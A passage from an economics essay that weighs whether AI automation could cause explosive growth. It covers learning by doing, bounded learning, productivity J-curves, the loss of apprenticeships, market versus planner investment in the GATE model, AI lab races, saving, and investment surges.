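| 0.2 | 15% | 67% | 167 |
| 1/3 (Wright's airframes) | 26% | 44% | 100 |
| 0.4 | 32% | 33% | 83 |

Nobody does research in this economy, but technology improves faster as output grows. Under full automation, any θ above zero leads to a singularity. In the earlier case, where technology improved at a fixed rate, full automation made growth rise forever without reaching infinity.

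The historical record limits how large θ can be. If the workforce grows by 1% a year and α is 0.4, a θ of 0.4 would account for all of the 2% annual growth in US output per person, leaving no role for research. A θ of 0.2 would account for a quarter of it.

An explosion driven by learning alone would also be slow. At θ = 0.2, an economy just above the threshold would take many centuries to explode. If automation first raised growth to 30% by means other than learning, the 167 years in the table would fall to 17.

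Learning by doing makes little difference when research is also automated. Adding it to the output sector in Davidson and colleagues' model multiplies the weights on automated production and general research by 1/(1 − θ/(1 − α)), which is 1.5 at these values. With equal automation in all sectors, the threshold for an explosion falls only from 13% to 12%. Automating production alone could never cause an explosion in their original model, but with learning it does so at 67% automation, as in the simpler derivation.

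*Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, finds that a firm's past experience fades over time and that only part of it carries over to the next generation of an aircraft. If capital and experience both decay at fixed rates, the threshold stays the same, but a small economy above it can fail to grow because it loses capital and experience faster than it adds them. An economy above the threshold still explodes if both are already growing.

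### When research has to wait for experience

Trammell and Korinek give a condition for hyperbolic growth when research uses capital:

ξ/(1 − κ) > β

Here ξ (xi) is capital's exponent in research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Learning by doing is a special case with ξ = κ and β = 1/θ − 1, which gives the same threshold as the derivation above. At θ = 0.2 and 67% automation, both sides equal 4.

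But they discuss learning by doing mainly as a possible brake on growth. Useful discoveries may require information that only economic activity produces, and AI researchers could not make up for a shortage of it, however many or capable they were. AI itself may be an example. Recent models improved quickly because developers learned to use the text on the internet, and further advances may depend on recording what people learn as they work.

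If so, research can advance only as fast as the economy supplies new information, however many AI researchers there are. The software loop could otherwise run in weeks, but it would have to wait for information from farms, hospitals and factories. When that information grows in proportion to output, the condition for an explosion becomes r > 1 − κ, where r is the returns to research. With r at one third and α at 0.4, an explosion would require machines to do 44% of production tasks, even if AI already did all the research.

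This limit depends on how much information AI needs. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the data required to train a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. They put the remaining gap in data efficiency between AI and people at about four orders of magnitude, which would close in about 13 years at that pace. Even if AI systems learned as efficiently as people, they would still need experience, but they could share it among millions of copies.

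### Technologies that run out of lessons

Young (1993) argues in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* that experience with any one technology can raise productivity only up to a limit. His historical evidence is that technology has advanced unevenly, whereas it should have advanced fairly steadily if experience alone could raise productivity for ever, because people have always produced things. Europeans used for millennia a harness that half-strangled their horses, until the Avars brought a better one in the sixth century. China made extraordinary progress until the mid-thirteenth century and then almost none for about 600 years, although its population grew enormously. Young also cites 50 years of data on British steel rails, in which experience had no detectable effect during the last 25 years.

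In Young's model, inventors supply new goods, each of which starts out worse than the mature goods it might replace. Workers improve it until it reaches its limit, and after that making more of it teaches them nothing. If invention is too expensive for the size of the market, nobody invents, the remaining lessons run out and growth stops. If invention is cheap enough, inventors run ahead of what anyone can profitably make. Charles Babbage did this around 1832 with the analytical engine, a mechanical computer that needed more precise parts than British craftsmen could produce. Growth then settles at

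g = ψ × L/(2 + ψ × i)

where ψ (psi) is the speed at which each worker learns, L is the number of workers and i is the labour that one invention takes. Between these extremes, both invention and learning hold growth back.

AI might reduce the labor needed for invention to almost nothing. Setting i to zero still gives a constant growth rate, ψ × L/2, and the gain can be tiny. In an economy where learning is already the only constraint, growth is proportional to the number of production workers. If 5% of workers do research and AI lets them all move into production, growth rises from 2% to 2.1%. The gain would be larger in an economy where invention also limited growth, but growth would stop rising once learning became the only constraint.

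AI could also get around this limit. L counts people, but robots and AI systems might learn on the job too. If the economy could use its output to build more of them, L would grow with output and the growth rate would keep rising. Companies can also run simulations or build prototypes purely to learn from them. Young's limit does not cover that kind of learning, because Young considers it a form of research.

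If learning is bounded, the explosion in the derivation also becomes a level effect. Suppose learning can at most double productivity. Once it has, θ drops out of the condition, and output eventually settles at 2^(1/(1−κ)) times its old level. This is about 3.2 times in an economy without AI, but more than 300 times if machines do 80% of tasks. Even the larger gain could be slow. If investment was just replacing the 5% of capital that wears out each year, and productivity then doubled overnight, output would double at once, then grow at about 4.4% a year, with growth fading over the following centuries.

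Learning can still produce very rapid growth for a few decades. Lucas (1993), in *Making a Miracle*, looked for technologies that could explain growth episodes such as South Korea's and put most weight on learning by doing. On a curve like Wright's, productivity in a factory with steady yearly output is growing at about 33% a year after one year, 3.3% after ten and 1.1% after thirty. A country can therefore learn quickly for a long time only if its workers keep moving to goods they have more left to learn about making. Trade helps because the country can export the new goods instead of waiting for its own consumers to want them.

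The moves are worthwhile only if some experience carries over, as it often does. Young gives the example of fourteenth-century craftsmen whose practice casting church bells helped them make bronze cannons.

Like other catch-up growth, growth from learning by doing ends at the frontier, where workers have to wait for someone to invent new goods. A burst of inventions from AI could give the whole world a backlog of unfamiliar goods to learn to make, much as South Korea once had. Growth would surge until the backlog was gone. If AI kept adding to the backlog faster than people and machines could learn, the surge would not end.

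### Why the gains can arrive late

Firms have to learn how to use a new technology as well as how to make it. They redesign jobs, retrain staff and rewrite procedures, which takes labour away from ordinary production. National statistics count most of this effort as a cost rather than as investment in know-how. Measured productivity can therefore dip or stagnate before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

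Steam power took a century to spread through American factories. James Watt invented the separate condenser in 1765, but Young notes that the steam engine was still mainly a pump for mines then. It became useful as a general source of power only after John Wilkinson worked out how to bore accurate cylinders in 1776 and William Murdock devised gearing in 1781 that turned the piston's motion into rotation. As late as 1869, waterwheels and turbines supplied 48% of the primary power in US manufacturing.

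A simple example shows how a J-curve changes a surge. Suppose each firm spends two years reorganising, with output 5% lower than before, and then produces 20% more than before. If all firms start together, total output falls by 5% and then jumps by 26%. If they start at an even pace over ten years, the dip almost disappears:

| Years | Yearly change in output, as a share of its original level |
|---|---|
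| 1–2 | −0.5% |
| 3–10 | +2% |
| 11–12 | +2.5% |

In both cases, reorganisation delays the gains by two years and makes the last part of the rise steeper, but output still ends up 20% higher. The J-curve changes the timing of a level effect but not its size. In a feedback loop, a fixed adoption delay works like time to build and does not change the threshold.

Research in Denmark by Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had spread widely and that workplaces had reorganised tasks around them, but the effects on productivity were modest and those on earnings were barely measurable. Trammell and Korinek cite this research, as does Ide, an economist at IESE Business School. The results are consistent with the bottom of a J-curve, but also with a technology that has small benefits. If the J-curve explanation is right, firms that adopted AI early should pull ahead of similar firms within a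 few years.

### If machines do the novices' work

Automation could also damage the way people learn. Junior bankers, lawyers and surgeons do routine work partly to watch experts use judgement that nobody can fully write down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which such expertise passes only from person to person, through work. In this model, automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately but lowers growth in the long run.

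In the 2026 revision of the model, people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Each expert hires several novices, and each novice acquires that expert's skill. The most skilled experts therefore pass their skill to more than one successor, which raises the average skill of the next generation. With n novices per expert, output grows by a factor of n^b each generation, where b is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. If n = 2, b = 0.5 and a generation lasts 20 years, growth is about 1.7% a year. If machines take over a tenth of the novices' work, n falls to 1.8 and growth to 1.5%. At n = 1 growth would stop, because each expert would train only one novice.

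This can happen even if novices keep their jobs. Novices the best experts no longer need go to work for less skilled experts and learn less, so counting entry-level jobs would miss the damage.

The 2025 version includes a rough estimate for the United States, starting from 2% growth and assuming that 65% of it comes from passing on expertise. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers long-run growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30% by 0.35 points. Ide combines these losses with other economists' forecasts of AI's immediate benefits. The table compares output with what it would have been without automation.

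| Entry-level tasks automated | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Gains gone by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.7% | −1.2% | −3.8% | Year 29 |
| 30% | +7.0% | −5.0% | −19.8% | Year 35 |

In the second row, growth is about 2.7% a year for a decade and eventually settles at 1.65%, so the acceleration is bounded and leaves growth lower than at the start. The size of the loss is very uncertain. If skill varies less among experts, the loss from automating 30% of tasks falls from 0.35 points to about 0.1. Even automating every entry-level task would lower growth by only 1.4 points under the same formula. A loss of that size would matter a lot if AI's other effects were modest, but hardly at all in an economy growing by 20% a year.

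Automation can also give novices more chances to learn. If machines let the best experts run more projects at once, those experts may train more novices in total. New kinds of junior work would help too. Electronic spreadsheets, for example, replaced clerks who did arithmetic but gave junior analysts data to clean and formulas to check.

Early evidence is mixed but fits the pessimistic case better. Hosseini and Lichtinger, whom Ide cites, found in 2025 that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. Another study Ide cites found gains in jobs and pay for younger workers. None of this research follows displaced juniors to their next jobs, so it cannot show whether they now learn from weaker mentors.

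The pessimistic result depends on expertise passing only between people. In the 2025 version, Ide also considers AI assistants that give novices expert advice. These assistants make up for part of the loss, but they also weaken the incentive to learn by working with an expert. If they can explain their advice in a way that people absorb, the whole workforce starts from a higher level of skill. Otherwise, each new generation has to rely on the assistants again.

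More would change if AI systems held the expertise and did the experts' work. Developers could copy the best system in minutes, without waiting a generation, and no skill would disappear when someone retired. Copying alone would still give only a level effect, because the growth it produces would end once every system had the best available skill. Further growth would require new expertise, either from research or from the systems' own work. If every copy could learn from what all the others did, experience would build up with total output, as it does in the derivation above, and the loss of human apprenticeships would no longer limit growth.

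## Allocation by markets instead of a planner

Growth models represent decisions to invest in machines, training runs and research projects in three ways. The explosion condition assumes that fixed shares of output and labour go to each use. *GATE* has a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses all investment to make people as well off as possible over time. In a model with decentralised allocation, many firms and households each invest for their own gain.

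Real economies are closest to the third kind, which is the hardest to model because the results depend on how companies compete. Epoch AI chose a planner partly to avoid guessing how they would compete. As a result, GATE has no prices, wages or interest rates, and no company in it can hold back a product or rush one out to beat a rival.

Fixed shares are a better approximation than they seem. If companies always invest half as much as a planner would, that constant factor drops out of the growth rates. As with faster depreciation, the economy is poorer and explodes later, but the threshold for an explosion is the same. A difference between markets and a planner can prevent an explosion only if it makes investment fall increasingly far behind the planner's level as growth speeds up.

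### Benefits that firms cannot capture

A company rarely collects the full value of its discoveries, because rivals copy the ideas and customers often gain more than they pay. Companies therefore invest less in research than a planner would.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate part of this gap for AI models, using weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to most companies' models. When a company improves its model, some of its extra profit comes from customers it takes from rivals, which economists call business stealing. This profit benefits the company but not society, so it encourages too much investment. Buyers also get benefits they don't pay for, which leads companies to invest too little. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the business-stealing effect is 0.74 times as large as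 these unpaid benefits, so companies invest slightly too little overall. A planner would value a small improvement in capability 17% more than the company does.

That gap is modest, but it covers only the benefits to buyers of AI models, not the ideas that rival labs pick up from one another. It also assumes that rivals don't change their strategies in response.

Markets can also misallocate capital. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), using capital on a task adds to the data about that task, and other firms can benefit from the data. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the market directs extra capital to tasks with little data, but less than a planner would, because no firm earns the full reward for removing a weak link. Weak links would therefore disappear more slowly than they would under a planner.

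### Market power and short-lived profits

Companies with few competitors can charge well above cost. Zhang and colleagues use a median gross margin of 73%, at which buyers pay nearly four times what it costs to run a model. High prices lead firms to employ fewer digital workers, and Potlogea and Ho concede that GATE may expand the digital workforce too quickly because it leaves out market power. But the prospect of high profits also pays for research, so market power can raise investment in new models while lowering the use of existing ones. A constant markup changes the level of output but not the threshold.

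Competition from later innovations is a more serious obstacle, because an innovator earns profits only until someone develops something better. Trammell and Korinek point out that if innovations arrived ever faster, each would be profitable for an ever shorter time, until nobody had a reason to invest. Research could then stay slow even if resources for it were unlimited. They cite a model by Aghion and colleagues in which automating part of research lowers growth. In that model, innovation has two stages, and speeding up one shortens the time for which success in the other is profitable.

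AI models already have short commercial lives. On OpenRouter, a leading model version loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, and four fifths of the loss goes to newer models from rivals. To recover the cost of its own training run, such a version would have to be selling at a rate of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of launch.

Companies keep investing anyway because the market on OpenRouter grows about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, and because developers carry much of what they learn into later versions. That accumulated capability loses about 40% to 50% of its value a year, far less than any single version does.

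The first reason suggests that short-lived profits would stop an explosion if the cost of innovating grew as fast as the market. Suppose an innovation costs $1 billion and the leading product earns $10 billion a year. The innovator needs about five weeks in the lead to break even. If the market grows tenfold and the cost stays the same, half a week is enough, so innovations can arrive ten times as often. But if the cost also grows tenfold, the required lead stays at five weeks and progress cannot speed up. Nobody knows which will hold for AI, and the OpenRouter data cover too short a period to settle it.

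### Races and regulation

A race to be first can push investment above the level that would be best for everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its models and making them safer. A company that moves faster is more likely to win the market, but it bears only part of the added risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

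In Gan's main case, the race takes 18 months. A common rule limiting each company's research to the share that is best for the three together would stretch it to 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption, not a forecast. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose the matching amount of research. The companies in the model also gain nothing from serving customers during the race, so the model understates what they give up by doing research.

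Gan concludes that companies move too fast, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that they invest too little. The two results are compatible because only Gan includes the risk of catastrophe, and only Zhang and colleagues include the benefits to customers.

Some spending in a race also duplicates work, which the exponent λ in the ideas production function already allows for. High investment in a race can therefore produce less progress than a planner would by spending the same amount.

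Regulation usually lowers investment, but how much depends on the kind of rule. In Gan's model, one company's voluntary restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan finds the accord would not slow the race. Even strict limits on research mainly cause delay. By the model's formula, the 69-month path requires companies to cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to about 0.06%, because computing power doubles every six months and offsets much of the cut.

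Rules that reserve work for people can have a more lasting effect. GATE's developers give lawyers and judges as examples of jobs that regulation might protect. If the law permanently requires people for some task that research or chip production depends on, that task becomes a weak link that more AI cannot remove, and growth stays bounded.

### Why people might keep saving

Since people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, fast growth might reduce saving enough to deprive an explosion of investment. Trammell and Korinek argue that saving cannot fall that quickly. They consider an economy in which machines do all production, output is A × K, and A improves at a constant rate. The argument uses the Euler equation, a standard result about saving:

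growth rate of consumption = (interest rate − ρ)/η

Here ρ (rho) measures impatience, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η = 2, a quarter as much. The equation holds because people save more until the wellbeing they lose by giving up another dollar today equals what they gain from the larger sum later.

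With ρ at 2% and η at 2, an interest rate of 10% leads people to plan for consumption growth of 4% a year. At 30% they plan for 14%, and at 100% for 49%. The argument has four premises:

- The return on capital rises without limit, because A does.
- Savers receive that return as interest.
- η has an upper limit, however rich people become.
- The people who own the capital plan far ahead.

Together these imply that consumption growth also rises without limit, which is possible only if output growth does too. The share of output saved may fall, but not to zero. For η above 1, it approaches 1/η as returns rise. That is a half if η = 2 and a fifth if η = 5, the same round number used earlier for saving in rich countries today.

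The argument covers super-exponential growth without a singularity, but it also extends to an explosion. In the earlier example, 1% more capital raises output by 2% because output also pays for research. An individual investor receives only half of the total return on a new machine, since everyone benefits from the extra research. If impatience is negligible next to the returns, a planner saves 1/η of output and a market saves 1/(2η). Both shares are constant, so both economies explode. If the planner's economy takes 10 years to explode, the market economy takes 20.

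The third premise fails if people can consume so much that they have little use for more. Trammell and Korinek accept that saving decisions could stop the acceleration if η rose without limit, and quickly enough, as consumption increased. The fourth fails if most capital belongs to retired people who want to spend it soon. Trammell and Korinek cite several models of that kind, but also evidence that people who live mainly off capital save more than people who live off wages. Since automation shifts income towards the owners of capital, it could raise saving. The fourth premise is most likely to fail if the old sell their assets to spend the money and the young have only stagnant wages to buy them with.

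### When investors expect to lose their returns

The second premise is the easiest for politics to invalidate. Whether taxes or expropriation would stop a growth explosion depends on how they change as returns rise.

A tax that takes half of all returns leaves the other half, which still rises without limit. In the last example, if the government spends the revenue on consumption, saving falls by half and the explosion takes 40 years instead of 20.

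A fixed yearly risk of losing everything works like added impatience. With the same ρ and η as before, a 10% yearly risk cuts planned consumption growth from 6.5% to 1.5% when capital earns 15%, but only from 49% to 44% when capital earns 100%. Such a risk could keep an acceleration from starting, but it matters less as returns rise.

Growth is instead bounded if investors can never keep more than a certain return. For example, if a tax on excess profits leaves them at most 10% a year, however productive capital becomes, consumption growth cannot exceed 4%, and saving falls towards zero as machines improve. Expropriation could have the same effect if the risk rose with the amount that could be seized, as it well might when a few owners are becoming extremely rich. A government could still keep growth accelerating by investing the tax revenue itself.

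Doubt about AI works in a similar way. Investors who always think there is a 50% chance of getting the promised return behave much as if they faced a 50% tax. If they find higher promised returns less believable, the return they expect may have a ceiling. But this doubt should shrink as the returns arrive, whereas the risk of expropriation may grow.

### GATE's add-ons

GATE has optional settings that make its planner behave more like a market. One is a research wedge, which makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research into chips and software. With a wedge of 10, it plans as if each dollar of research spending had the effect of only ten cents. The planner makes a single plan on this assumption and never revises it, even when research turns out better than expected.

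The formula in the paper doesn't quite do this. It divides research spending by the wedge but omits a second division by the wedge that differentiation requires. As printed, with λ below 1, a larger wedge makes extra research look more attractive. With that division included, a wedge of 10 and λ = 0.5 would cut the apparent return to about a third. If the simulations use the printed formula, their results are weak evidence about the effect of uncaptured benefits.

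A second add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho used a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could eventually do all of them. Until AI passes 30%, the planner can't tell which is true and so invests cautiously. After that, the planner knows that full automation is possible, which is always the case in this add-on.

Finally, users can stop workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones, which makes the remaining human tasks scarcer.

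With all three changes, world output grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, well below the rate in the default version. But growth still exceeds 30% a year around full automation.

This result is weaker evidence than it appears. At 40% automation, the planner's doubts are already gone because AI has passed the 30% mark. Near full automation, workers' inability to change tasks hardly matters because few tasks still need them. So the simulations show that early doubts and immobile workers delay very fast growth. They don't test lasting doubts, such as uncertainty about whether robots can do physical work, or a fear of expropriation that grows with profits.

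### The $25 trillion puzzle

The $25 trillion that GATE's planner invests in AI in 2025 is about 24% of world output. Actual spending was far lower. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud companies for about $325 billion in total capital spending that year. The companies spent about $410 billion (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). By late October 2026, they had spent more than $515 billion of the $720 billion to $740 billion they planned to spend that year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

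| | Amount | GATE's $25 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's planner, 2025 | $25 trillion | 1 |
| Same, with research wedge and uncertainty | About $16 trillion | 1.6 |
| Four companies, spent in 2025 | About $410 billion | 61 |
| Four companies, planned for 2026 | About $730 billion | 34 |

The comparison is rough because some of this capital is not for AI and other companies also invest, but neither problem is large enough to close the gap.

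The planner invests so much because automating work sooner would be very valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all that work at little cost, having it six months earlier would be worth about $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why investors spend much less. Companies capture only part of the benefits, and nobody knows how far automation will go or what it will cost to automate physical work. Investors may also expect regulation or punitive taxes, follow one another, or assume that the future will resemble the past. Another possibility is that the model is wrong in ways that investors can see.

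Potlogea and Ho find that the research wedge alone barely changes investment in 2025, and that adding uncertainty lowers it only to about 15% of world output. But the wedge applies only to research, so the planner still counts the full benefit of every chip and data centre. Suppose instead that a company expects to keep a tenth of the total gain and thinks there is a 50% chance that full automation is possible. Reaching it six months sooner is then worth $1.25 trillion to the company, less than twice what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. On these illustrative figures, ordinary market incentives could account for most of the gap.

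Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm that AI development may cause. The gap is at least as much evidence that GATE overstates the returns. Supply delays also hold down investment. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

### Surges from moving resources

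Markets can also change investment shares suddenly, which the explosion condition does not account for. If AI makes research more profitable, companies will move workers and computing power into it. The gain is a level effect because shares cannot exceed 100%. But growth can look much like the start of an explosion while the shift lasts.

Suppose AI does all research and the returns to research are one third, with λ = 1 and β = 3. Research at first uses 3% of all computing power. Companies double that share every year for five years, until almost no computing power is left to move into research. Total computing power grows by 4% a year throughout. The table shows how fast technology improves at each date, with rates continuously compounded.

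| Year | Research's share of computing power | Growth rate of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 12% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 24% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 96% | 17% |
| 6 | 96% | 12% |
| 10 | 96% | 5.4% |
| 25 | 96% | 2.3% |

The growth rate almost doubles every year for the first two years but eventually returns to its old level, leaving technology about 3.2 times as high as it would otherwise have been. The middle column shows the cause of this pattern. Someone who saw only the right-hand column up to year 3 could easily conclude that an explosion had begun.

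Such a surge could be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Spending on computers and similar equipment is less than 2% of US output, so it has plenty of room to grow.

The effect is smaller where research already has a large share. In Gan's model, companies that put half their computing power into research take 18 months to reach the final stage. If they put all of it into research, they would still take almost 15 months, and if they put in a quarter, they would take only 22.

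Today's AI boom is partly a surge of this kind. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending will have nearly tripled in two years. World output has grown far more slowly, so AI spending is a rising share of it. At this pace, the companies' spending would reach 24% of world output in six or seven years, and the share could hardly rise much further.

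Under the explosion condition, a one-off increase in the share of output spent on computing would raise growth for a time without bringing the economy any closer to the threshold. In the earlier case where AI does 10% of tasks in every sector, doubling that share eventually multiplies AI labour by about 16 and raises output by about 50%. Spread over ten years, this would add roughly four percentage points to annual growth.

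A temporary surge can lead to a lasting acceleration if it changes what machines can do. Trammell and Korinek expect that automating research would speed up the development of machines able to do all other work. Growth would then continue after companies had finished moving resources into research, because production would no longer depend on people.
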